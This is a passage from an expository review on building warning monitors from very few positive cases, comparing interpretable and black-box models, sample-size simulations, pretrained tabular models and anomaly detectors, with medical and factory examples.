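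An epidemic model with two parameters shows how such knowledge can help. In the model, an infected person infects others at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. That rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early case counts fit both versions equally well. The first version predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 5%. A doctor who has observed that patients stay infectious for around ten days can choose between them without waiting for more cases. Reading the model helps here because D stands for something that can be observed outside the dataset.

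Reading the weights of a small monitor built on a pretrained representation would not reveal some problems in the representation itself. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from different random starts, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. But the correlation between each version's gender associations for jobs and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and part of this variation came from the original training that produced the representations.

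### Rudin's case for transparent models

Accuracy is only part of Rudin's case. She also objects to keeping a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for people to understand) and adding a second model to explain it. If the second model agrees with the first in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the first in the other 10%, and even where they agree, it may use different inputs. A transparent model doesn't need a second model to explain it. Its users can also see what it leaves out, so a nurse using a points score can take into account relevant facts that the score doesn't include.

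Complicated models also allow more mistakes. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, has more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin also found that reading models improves the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about how it was produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The benefit could be greater with ten positives, since one wrongly recorded failure would be a tenth of them.

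For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Neither rule helps much when positive cases are scarce, because no one can show that two models are equally accurate. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the seller of a neural network must show that it is better than a points score, the points score is used by default, but if an objector must show that the points score is as good, the network stays.

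### The case for testing instead

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against critics who say that giving it priority may be a "lethal prejudice". The critics argue that a less accurate model misdiagnoses more patients, and they see no reason to accept that harm for the sake of an explanation when medicine often works without one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

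Plausible medical theories have led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers who hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A would prevent lung cancer stopped their trial early because participants taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. If experts can be this wrong about treatments, a doctor's approval of a model's rules may also be weak evidence that the model works. A doctor who can read the model may even mistake its associations for causes. The critics therefore want builders to validate each model for a specific task, on data from varied settings and then in trials, and to keep checking it in use.

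Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also urge validation, but make the narrower criticism that current methods for explaining black boxes are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Rudin also distrusts such explanations, and the criticism doesn't apply to a points score that people can read directly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with a black box more accurate. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares explanations, reliance on a model's track record, and models that are interpretable by design, and finds interpretable design the most promising. A review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, accepts the case against autonomous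 black boxes but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A monitor that only alerts a doctor to cases is not autonomous in this sense.

The advice to validate assumes that someone can collect enough cases. Doctors could observe the effects of aspirin in large numbers of patients, and cancer trials can keep recruiting until they have enough deaths to analyze. For an event with ten known cases, a strict ban on unvalidated monitors would exclude both the points score and the neural network. The hospital would then rely on its staff, and no one has validated their ability to spot the event either. Waiting for more cases may still be right if a poor monitor would do more harm than having no monitor.

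When cases are scarce, the inspector may also lack the knowledge needed to judge a model. A neurologist can judge a seizure score fitted to ten local patients because doctors have studied seizures in many thousands of others. No one has comparable experience with a kind of AI misbehaviour that has occurred only a handful of times. Inspection is therefore most useful when the builder has few cases but experts already understand the problem well from others.

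Some tests need no labelled positives. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records depended on hospital routine as well as on the patient's physiology. They altered the recorded time of day in the test data and checked how the predictions changed. If a prediction changes, the network depends on the time, whether or not the patient later had a kidney injury. A builder with ten positives can therefore run such a test on thousands of negatives, but must first suspect that the network uses the time of day.

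### Asthma in a pneumonia model

In the best-known example supporting inspection, researchers found a pattern they had not thought to look for. In the mid-1990s, they trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

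*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the rule arose. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. The pattern was true, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home would have withdrawn the treatment that caused it. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what other such patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct its weight by hand.

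About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. To the usual sum of one curve per input, they added terms for pairs of inputs:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The model had 46 single terms and ten pairs, and a person can view each pair as a heat map. On 4,352 test patients, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two tree ensembles. It, too, predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

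Because the model adds its terms together, an expert can change one without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues shift every term so that it averages zero over the training patients, which means that deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. The expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Removing asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because related inputs such as wheezing could take over its effect. The new value of the asthma term has to come from medical judgement, because asthmatics in the data usually received intensive care, and their outcomes can't show how many would have died at home. A test on the same data would probably favour the unedited model.

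Labels were plentiful in this case. The data included 1,542 deaths, more than enough for the usual tests. Inspecting the model revealed a flaw that no number of further patients from the same hospitals could have revealed, because their outcomes would only have confirmed the pattern. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk might have revealed it, but would have harmed the asthmatics.

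Whether the asthma rule is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under normal care should keep it. He also says that nobody needs a medical background to question the rule, which makes it an easy test for someone inspecting the model. Other parts of the additive model were harder to judge. The estimated risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but the jump at 86 could also have been an artefact. The estimated risk was the same for all heart rates from 40 to 120 because the dataset contained no values in that range. Apparently, someone had entered all normal rates as zero. Reading the model exposed the problem, but the missing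 values could not be recovered that way.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Rudin's example of a hidden flaw is a neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. It responded to the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals mostly use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease without showing anything about the lungs. The network could have performed much worse at a hospital that labelled its images differently.

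Rudin argues that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the network, would have made this impossible to overlook. But Zech and colleagues found the problem in a black box, by testing the network on X-rays from other hospitals and using image attribution, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the score. So the case supports looking at what a model relies on, but it doesn't show that the model has to be transparent.

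Image attribution is also limited because its maps locate the evidence but don't show how the network uses it. Rudin shows maps of a dog photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A map can reveal that a network relies on a printed word, because the word lies outside the lungs. But if the network relied on differences in contrast between two machines, the map might highlight the lungs and look reasonable.

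Testing at other hospitals could catch both shortcuts, but it needs labelled positives from those hospitals. A builder can check whether the model relies on the printed word without any labels, by covering the word and seeing whether the scores change. D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar shortcut in a network for diagnosing skin lesions, which relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspected cancers. A builder could run the same kind of check there by removing the marks from a few images, without knowing which patients had cancer.

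### How much an inspection is worth

Case reports describe flaws that somebody found. They can't show how often inspectors miss a flaw or reject a sound rule, because nobody knows how many flaws and sound rules there were in total. The pneumonia project has one documented miss. The additive model predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, as it did for those with asthma, and probably for the same reason. Caruana believes that the neural network of the 1990s had also learned this, but the readable rules had not, so the researchers didn't notice it at the time. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned from the same data.

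Large models are also hard to inspect even when every part is readable. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with 4,456 terms, to predict whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. At one minute per term, an expert would need about 74 hours to read them all. They instead examined the predictions for three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. This can explain a prediction, but it could easily miss a flaw that affects other patients.

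In the factory example, an inspection can be compared with a test by how much each changes the odds that a warning sign is real. Suppose the engineer accepts 80% of real signs and 20% of irrelevant ones. The engineer's approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the builder instead observes one new failure and the sign is present, the odds rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The approval raises the odds more than one such failure would, but less than two would. For an engineer who accepts 95% of real signs and 5% of irrelevant ones, the factor is 19, which is between the effects of three and four such failures.

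With one real sign among about a dozen candidates, each candidate has about an 8% chance of being real. Approval by the first engineer raises that to 27%, and approval by the second raises it to 63%. Either improvement would help a builder with ten positives, but the builder would still need more evidence before relying on the sign. The comparison applies only to accidental patterns. For a flaw like the asthma rule, more labels of the same kind do not help, and inspection may be the only safe way to find it. The acceptance rates in this example are invented. To measure real ones, researchers have to know which rules in a model are false before they give it to inspectors.

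## Simulations in which the true answer is known

In a simulation, researchers choose a formula that gives each artificial patient a true risk, say 20%, and then draw at random whether that patient has the event. They can therefore compare every prediction with the true risk and know which rules are false. A hospital's records contain only the outcome, so nobody can check whether 20% was right for a particular patient.

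Simulations also let researchers repeat the experiment. A builder with ten positives gets one sample and one monitor, which may be unusually good or bad. Researchers can simulate hundreds of samples of the same size, train a monitor on each, and test them all on as many new cases as needed. Averaging the results at each sample size gives a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training data. More repeats reduce the random error that remains. If an outcome occurs in about 50% of 150 repeats, that share has a standard error of four percentage points.

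*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two targets for the size of a training sample. Each is the smallest number of patients at which models trained on random samples of that size perform well enough across the whole population. The looser target requires the models' average performance to exceed a chosen level. The stricter one, called assurance, requires at least 80% of the models to exceed that level. Suppose half of all samples of 500 patients give an excellent monitor and the other half a poor one. The average may be acceptable, but a hospital that can collect only one sample has an even chance of getting a poor monitor. Methods whose fitted models change a lot from one sample to the next, such as deep neural networks, need more data for assurance.

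### Events per variable

An older measure of the amount of training data is events per variable. A 1996 simulation gave rise to the rule that a regression needs at least ten. By this rule, ten positives are enough for one predictor. Every candidate predictor counts, even if the builder later drops it. If the builder of a five-item points score used ten positives to pick those items from 50 candidates, the score has 0.2 events per variable, not 2.

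Shamsutdinova and colleagues consider the rule of ten too crude, because it ignores how strong the predictors are and how closely they are related. An accurate estimate of the AUC can require 20 events per variable, while five can be enough if the predictors are weakly correlated and the method penalises large weights. In one of their examples, with ten predictors and an event rate of 6.3%, the rule requires 100 events, or about 1,600 patients. Other ways of calculating the sample size for a logistic regression gave from 200 to 6,000 patients, partly because they are designed for different kinds of accuracy. Even two programs with the same target for the calibration slope gave 940 and 3,510. A builder therefore can't rely on events per variable to decide how many cases to collect, but it is still useful for comparing techniques on the same data.

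### Five techniques on three groups of patients

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared techniques using data from three groups of real patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury, and 3,181 with a minor head injury, 7.6% of whom had an abnormal brain scan. They copied each group 6 to 20 times to make a large artificial population. They then fitted a logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest (an average of many trees, each grown on a random part of the data), a neural network and a support vector machine (which separates positives from negatives with a boundary that can be curved) to each population.

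Van der Ploeg and colleagues then took each of the five fitted models in turn, treated its predictions as the patients' true risks, and drew new outcomes from them. They trained all five techniques on increasingly large samples from one half of the population, with 100 repetitions at each size, and tested them on the other half. They also measured optimism, the AUC on the training cases minus the AUC on new cases.

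The AUC of logistic regression on new patients levelled off at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Its optimism fell below 0.01 at 18 to 23 events per variable in the brain-injury group, but at 55 to 127 in the cancer group for most of the models used to generate the outcomes. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines needed far more events per variable, and were still unstable and over-optimistic above 200. In the cancer group, the random forest's optimism fell below 0.01 only when a random forest had also generated the outcomes, and then only at 850 events per variable. The minor-head-injury group provides no evidence about such high numbers, since its largest training sample had 729 events for 12 predictors, or about 61 events per variable.

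Single decision trees did badly, even with the largest training samples. The table gives AUCs on new patients when a logistic regression or a tree generated the outcomes.

| Patients | Source of the true risks | Logistic regression | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer | Regression | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| | Tree | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brain injury | Regression | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
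| | Tree | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Minor head injury | Regression | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| | Tree | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

When a regression had generated the outcomes, the tree did much worse than the regression, and with minor head injuries it was barely better than chance. When a tree had generated them, the tree still did no better than the regression, so having the wrong form for the data was not its only problem. Van der Ploeg and colleagues attribute its poor performance to the way trees split each continuous measurement in two at the best of all possible points, and assume interactions between predictors that may not exist. A tree also did worse on real heart-attack patients in Austin, Lee and colleagues (2012), *Regression trees for predicting mortality in patients with cardiovascular disease*, with an AUC of 0.77 against 0.85 for logistic regression.

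The study is weaker evidence against random forests than its title suggests. Deep trees fit their own training cases almost perfectly, so a forest's AUC on those cases is close to 1 and its optimism is large however well it does on new patients. On new patients, van der Ploeg and colleagues found forests about as good as logistic regression overall, although in the table they did worse whenever a regression had generated the outcomes. Because of this high optimism, a forest's results on its training data should never be trusted, but that is a smaller problem for a builder who tests on other cases.

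Copying the patients may have inflated the forests' results. With 6 to 20 copies of each patient, nearly every patient appeared in both the training half and the test half. A forest could learn one patient's risk and apply it to that patient's copies without learning patterns that apply to other patients. This may be one reason why the forest's AUC reached 0.99, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression, when a forest had generated the outcomes for the brain-injury group.

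### When boosted trees overtake a regression

*Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025) used enough real patients that it did not need copies. One of its datasets covers 217,216 people admitted to hospital with a heart attack or a related condition, of whom 6.3% died there. The study measured the average distance between a patient's predicted risk and true risk. According to a published formula, logistic regression needs a sample of 1,182 patients, about 75 of whom die, to keep this error to two percentage points. When the outcomes were generated by a regression, logistic regression had a median error of 1.6 points with a sample of that size.

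Boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, needed roughly two to three times the recommended sample size, even when a boosted model had generated the outcomes. Random forests missed the target with more than 12 times the recommended sample size, even when a forest had generated the outcomes. They predicted a risk of exactly zero for most patients, probably because deaths were rare and there were only ten predictors. A forest that can identify high-risk patients may still be useless for estimating how high their risk is.

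The most informative test used outcomes from a formula that had 320 parameters, included an interaction between every pair of predictors, and matched none of the techniques.

| Patients | Events per variable | Logistic regression | Boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 2,005 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 4,225 | 26.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 8,138 | 51.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
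| 15,105 | 95.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The numbers on the right are median errors in percentage points. Logistic regression could not represent the interactions, yet it was more accurate than boosting until the training data included about 270 deaths. After that, its error hardly fell, while boosting continued to improve. Logistic regression did better with 75 deaths because the data were too few to reveal the interactions.

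Machine learning needed five to ten times as much data as logistic regression on average in the comparison by Shamsutdinova and colleagues. It includes the results of both van der Ploeg and Kalaycıoğlu, so it doesn't independently confirm them. A builder who still wants a random forest or boosted trees can roughly estimate the sample size needed with the calculator in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its estimates were typically off by 25% for one common target.

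### Prediction without fitting

All these techniques learn only from the training sample, whereas pretrained tabular models are first trained on millions of artificial tables. Their developers give each table its own relation between the columns and the outcome, hide some of the outcomes, and adjust a large neural network until it predicts the hidden outcomes well from the rest of the table.

After that, the network's weights stay fixed. A hospital enters the records and outcomes of its 200 past patients along with a new patient's data, and the network computes the new patient's risk in a single pass. The result approximates an average over the relations that occurred in pretraining, in which those that fit the 200 patients well count for more. The process doesn't produce coefficients or rules that a doctor could inspect.

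Ebrahim compared three such models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression. With few events, an irrelevant sign can seem predictive by chance, as in the earlier factory example, and an ordinary regression then gives patients with that sign far too high a risk. As *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* explains, a regression fitted to few cases tends to make predictions that are too extreme, and penalties counter this by shrinking the weights towards zero. But choosing the strength of the penalty also takes data. In *To tune or not to tune*, Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues cite evidence that one common kind of penalised regression can have highly variable calibration slopes in small samples. Ebrahim's regression avoids this by using a penalty of fixed strength, and then adjusts the intercept so that the average predicted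 risk equals the observed event rate.

The simulated patients had eight characteristics, seven of which affected risk. In three versions of the simulation, Ebrahim made the log-odds of the event depend on those seven in a straight line, through curves, or through interactions. A fourth version used a different formula for turning the sum into a risk. Combining these four versions with event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% and samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients gave 48 main scenarios. Ten more tested harder conditions, such as many useless predictors. Before the main run, Ebrahim registered the design and the rules for declaring one model better.

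By average calibration error, TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to the regression in 44 of the 48 scenarios and better in four. Mitra-v2 was equivalent in 44 and better in two, and the comparison was inconclusive in the other two. Every clear advantage occurred with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events (0.75 per variable). In those scenarios, TabPFN-3.5 reduced the error by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points. This is a useful gain when the average risk is 3% and the regression's error was 1.9 points in the simplest case. The regression's median calibration slope in that case was 0.53. With that slope, if the regression predicted 16 times higher odds for one patient than for another, the true odds would typically be about 4.3 times higher (16^0.53).

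Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 predictors, event rates of 2% to 40% and 150 to 4,000 patients. The pretrained models beat the regression by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of these, mostly small samples with many predictors, and were never worse by that much. They did better here than in the fixed scenarios, and a model fitted to the random designs reproduced only 12 to 15 of the 48 original comparisons. The advantage of pretraining therefore seems to depend on the number of predictors, which the 48 scenarios held at eight. A builder with 30 measurements and a few dozen events has more to gain from pretraining than those scenarios suggest.

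The additive model, one of the most readable in the study, was the worst method at 200 patients. Its average error was 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points across the event rates and outcome shapes, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the penalised regression. It was the worst even when the true risks followed smooth curves, the one non-linear shape that an additive model can represent exactly. There were too few events to estimate its six curves, each of which could bend in several ways. Caruana's additive model for pneumonia, by contrast, was fitted to data that included 1,542 deaths.

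### Unreliable risks from 3,000 patients

Ebrahim counted a model as calibrated if its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the truth, its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1, and its intercept was within 0.1 of zero. The limit on the average was stricter at the 3% event rate. With 3,000 patients and event rates of 10% or 30%, the penalised regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 produced calibrated models in 63% to 83% of samples. At a 3% event rate, they did so in only 35% to 50%, even though such a sample has about 90 events, or 11 per variable, which satisfies the rule of ten.

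Hardly any method met an assurance target of 80% of samples. At event rates of 3% and 10%, none met it at any sample size up to 3,000. Published formulas gave required sizes of only 323 to 1,845 patients in these scenarios. These formulas are designed to produce an average slope of about 0.9, so many samples of that size will fall below it. Even a regression of exactly the right form missed the target, so the cause is the shortage of data. Neither a readable form nor pretraining overcame that shortage.

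TabICLv2 did much worse at its standard settings. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, at most 3% of its models were calibrated. Much of the problem seems to come from the developer's default of dividing the log-odds by 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. At a 10% event rate, changing this number to 1 raised the share of calibrated models from about 10% to between 62% and 71%. A hospital would be unlikely to identify this cause from the predictions, but it could find the error by comparing predicted and actual risks on enough of its own patients.

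### Repairing the risks with local patients

Recalibration adjusts a finished model to local patients without training it again. The simplest version shifts all log-odds by the same amount, so it estimates one number. Logistic recalibration estimates two, a and b in

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

A value of b below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate. Isotonic regression replaces the formula with any rising sequence of steps, so it can correct more complicated errors but needs more data.

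Recalibrating on only 100 local patients can make a model worse. With 500, the effect depended on how good the model already was. For the penalised regression developed on 200 patients at a 3% event rate, logistic recalibration cut the error from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points. But for models developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, it mostly added noise, raising the error of the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Isotonic regression, the most flexible of the three recalibration methods, gave the worst results with both 100 and 500 patients.

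After logistic recalibration on 500 patients, the pretrained models were no better than the regression in any scenario. So pretraining mainly helps builders who can't collect that many more labels. A builder who developed a model on 200 patients, then obtained 500 more from the same hospital, could also retrain on all 700. Recalibration makes more sense when the model comes from somewhere else and the event rate differs.

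Ebrahim also tested an automatic rule that recalibrates a model if a statistical test finds an error, then warns if a further test still finds one. The warnings were right in 86% to 88% of cases. But of the models that had needed recalibration and then passed without a warning, only about half were calibrated well enough.

### Fourteen detectors on simulated faults

A factory may need only a ranking of parts by suspicion, and it usually has thousands of healthy parts. Wheat and colleagues tested 14 detectors in that setting. Their healthy parts form three clusters, and their faulty parts are spread around a sphere, with either two or ten measurements per part. Because they knew both distributions, they could calculate the ideal score for a part with measurements x:

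log(probability density of x among faulty parts / probability density of x among healthy parts).

The ideal detector has an AUC of 0.99 with either two or ten measurements. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it still misses 7% of faults with two measurements and 15% with ten. No detector can miss fewer, however many labels it has, because some faulty parts look exactly like healthy ones.

Some detectors learned from healthy parts alone, including two that compare each part with its nearest neighbours. Supervised detectors learned to separate faulty from healthy parts, and semi-supervised detectors combined the two approaches. The best semi-supervised detector, XGBOD, feeds the scores of several unsupervised detectors into boosted trees. The table shows the range of AUCs that covered 95% of runs with ten measurements and 0.5% of training parts faulty.

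| Faulty parts in training | Nearest neighbours | XGBOD | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.36–0.92 |
| About 10 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.89–0.97 | 0.51–0.95 |
| About 25 | 0.97 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.92–0.97 |
| About 50 | 0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.95–0.98 |

With five faulty parts, the support vector machine could rank parts worse than chance, while the nearest-neighbour detector was already close to its best. More faulty parts barely improved the nearest-neighbour detector but greatly improved the other two. Below about 20 faulty parts, the detectors that learn from healthy parts performed best in almost every setting. Between 30 and 50, detectors that use faulty parts overtook them. After that, the semi-supervised methods performed best when there were ten measurements, and the supervised methods performed best when there were two.

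Larger datasets contain more healthy parts as well as more faults, so Wheat and colleagues also varied the two separately. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 parts while keeping the number of faults fixed rarely made a significant difference. A builder with ten known faults should therefore spend any labelling budget on finding more faults, and can probably stop collecting healthy parts after the first thousand or so, at least for ranking.

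The nearest-neighbour detectors still used some labels, because Wheat and colleagues removed the known faults from the training data and used them to choose the number of neighbours. A good ranking also didn't ensure a usable threshold. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, but in at least one in 40 runs with 1,000 training parts, one nearest-neighbour detector flagged almost every healthy part.

Choosing among the 14 detectors was also risky. With five faulty parts, each round of cross-validation had only one faulty part to test on. When Wheat and colleagues picked the detector with the best validation AUC, its AUC on new parts was in some runs 0.13 lower with ten measurements, and up to 0.48 lower with two. With 50 faulty parts, the largest typical drop was 0.02 to 0.04. Detectors with many parameters were more likely to have the highest validation AUC without being the best. A builder with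 five faulty parts may do better by choosing a nearest-neighbour method in advance than by comparing detectors through cross-validation.

### Constraint, prior training and readability

The successful methods all used some source of knowledge other than the positives. Logistic regression assumes that risk steadily rises or falls with each predictor, and a penalty adds the assumption that most effects are small. A nearest-neighbour detector assumes that faulty parts lie away from healthy ones. A pretrained model uses what it learned from millions of other tables. Of these methods, only the regression gives a formula that a person can read.

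Readable models can lack such constraints. To choose its first condition from ten continuous measurements on 200 patients, a tree searches up to 10 × 199 = 1,990 possible cut-offs. The chosen condition may be as short as "older than 62", but the search had many opportunities to find a cut-off that fit by chance. A logistic regression on the same data estimates 11 numbers, and a points score that a specialist wrote in advance requires no estimates. With ten positives, the amount of searching and fitting used to build a model matters more than the length of the final model.

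A constraint also has to be roughly true. In Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues' second dataset, from patients with heart failure, the true risk followed curves. With about 330 deaths in the training data, a regression limited to straight lines had an error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for boosting and 2.8 for a regression that allowed curves. With about 1,180 deaths, the errors were 4.0, 3.3 and 1.5. A doctor who knew that both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous could have put a curve into the regression from the start. Using this kind of knowledge reduces the amount of data needed more than switching to a method that has to learn the curve from the data.

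### What simulated data leave out

The results depend on how the outcomes were generated. In van der Ploeg's study, each technique usually did best on outcomes it had generated itself, which the researchers call a home advantage. Pretrained tabular models may have a similar advantage in any simulation, since they learned from simulated tables. Ebrahim checked this by assigning invented risks to real patients based on their characteristics. TabPFN-3.5 kept median slopes between 0.97 and 1.08. The penalised regression did worse than before, with slopes of 0.81 to 0.83 for 3,000 trauma patients, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the pure simulation. This suggests that the tidy data in the pure simulation had favoured the regression more than it favoured the pretrained model.

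Most simulators draw each predictor from a simple distribution, often independently of the others. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that such data lack the skewed values and closely related predictors found in real records, and that even recent tools don't readily handle repeated measurements or patients grouped by hospital. Guidance on missing values is also undeveloped. Because of these problems, a builder generally needs more cases than a simulation indicates.

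In the factory simulation, faults in training and in use came from the same distribution, and every label was correct. Real factories also have new kinds of fault. A supervised detector trained on 50 faults of known kinds could miss these, while a nearest-neighbour detector might catch them, so in a factory where new faults are common, the crossover probably comes later than 30 to 50 faults. Wheat and colleagues also assumed that someone had already reduced the raw signals to a few useful measurements. None of these studies trained a monitor on images, text or the activations of a language model, where there are thousands of inputs and a small monitor depends on the quality of a pretrained representation.

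Nobody in these simulations read a model and changed it, either. One of Ebrahim's harder scenarios added 22 noise predictors to the original eight. With 500 patients and a 10% event rate, the sample has about 50 events for 30 predictors, or 1.7 events per variable. A specialist who recognised and removed all 23 useless predictors (the 22 added and one of the original eight) could raise this to about 7 without any new labels. But the simulated predictors have no names, so no specialist could tell which were useless.

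## Benchmarks on patient records, machine sensors and factory images

Recorded data contain real measurements, missing values and naturally occurring faults, but nobody knows the true risk of each case. Benchmarks therefore compare monitors by how well their scores match the recorded labels. The best monitor depends strongly on whether the input is a table, a stream of sensor readings or an image.

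### Neural networks and logistic regression on patient records

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed clinical prediction studies and found that machine learning did no better on average than logistic regression. The review predates the pretrained tabular models that Ebrahim tested, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok explain the result in *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024), and their explanation still applies. Many columns in a patient record are already informative, because medical researchers have spent decades finding good measurements. HbA1c, a protein in the blood that indicates blood sugar levels, is a well-tested marker for diabetes, so a neural network has little to gain by working out its own features. Hospital databases are also small for deep learning. They typically cover a few hundred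 thousand patients, few of whom have any particular disease, whereas translation systems are trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs.

Before using logistic regression, someone must reduce each series of measurements to a few numbers, such as an average, which loses the order of events. Suttaket and colleagues designed rational logistic regression to keep that order. Suppose it has learned a pattern with two steps, a rise in a kidney marker followed by a fall in blood pressure. On each day of the record, the model can move to the next step or stay where it is, and a small logistic regression gives each option a weight between 0 and 1. If a patient's first day matches the first step with a weight of 0.9, staying there on the second day has a weight of 0.95, and the third day matches the second step with a weight of 0.8, this path scores 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.68. The highest-scoring path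 determines the pattern's score.

With one step and one day, the model is an ordinary logistic regression. Suttaket and colleagues argue that the model needs less data than a deep network because its form rules out most other patterns. They report that it predicted better than existing models on four medical tasks. A doctor can also read each pattern as a possible course of the disease.

*Does Deep Learning REALLY Outperform Non-deep Machine Learning for Clinical Prediction* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a large advantage for deep networks. The data came from 40,336 intensive-care patients, 7.3% of whom developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three networks received the hourly measurements, while seven other models received summaries such as the maximum and average. With 36,303 training patients, the networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.75 for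 a random forest and 0.63 for logistic regression.

Much of this gap may come from how Liao and colleagues calculated the AUCs. If a model gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUC is the average of its recall and the share of negatives it leaves unflagged. Logistic regression flagged 26.6% of the patients with sepsis and left 99.6% of the others unflagged, which gives (0.266 + 0.996)/2 = 0.631, its reported AUC. The AUCs of the other six simpler models also match this formula, but the networks' AUCs don't, so the networks' AUCs apparently come from graded scores and the others' from yes-or-no answers. Applying the formula to the networks gives AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82.

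Even this smaller lead depends on the thresholds. The network with the highest AUC flagged 66% of the patients with sepsis and 2.1% of the others, while the random forest flagged 51% and 0.8%. A lower threshold for the random forest might have closed some of the gap.

The results for small training sets are more convincing. Liao and colleagues trained every model on samples of 100 or more patients, and the networks did not outperform the other models in the small samples, even though the calculation seems to have favoured them. They did better only with thousands of patients. At this base rate, 2,000 patients include about 145 with sepsis, so a hospital with ten known cases has far fewer than the networks needed.

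### Choosing among readable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares readable methods on 216 tables of real data. On the 137 tables where the outcome was a number, the methods that usually did best were an additive model built from boosted trees and a search for a short formula. The properties of a table, such as how close to linear its relationships were, predicted fairly reliably which method would do best.

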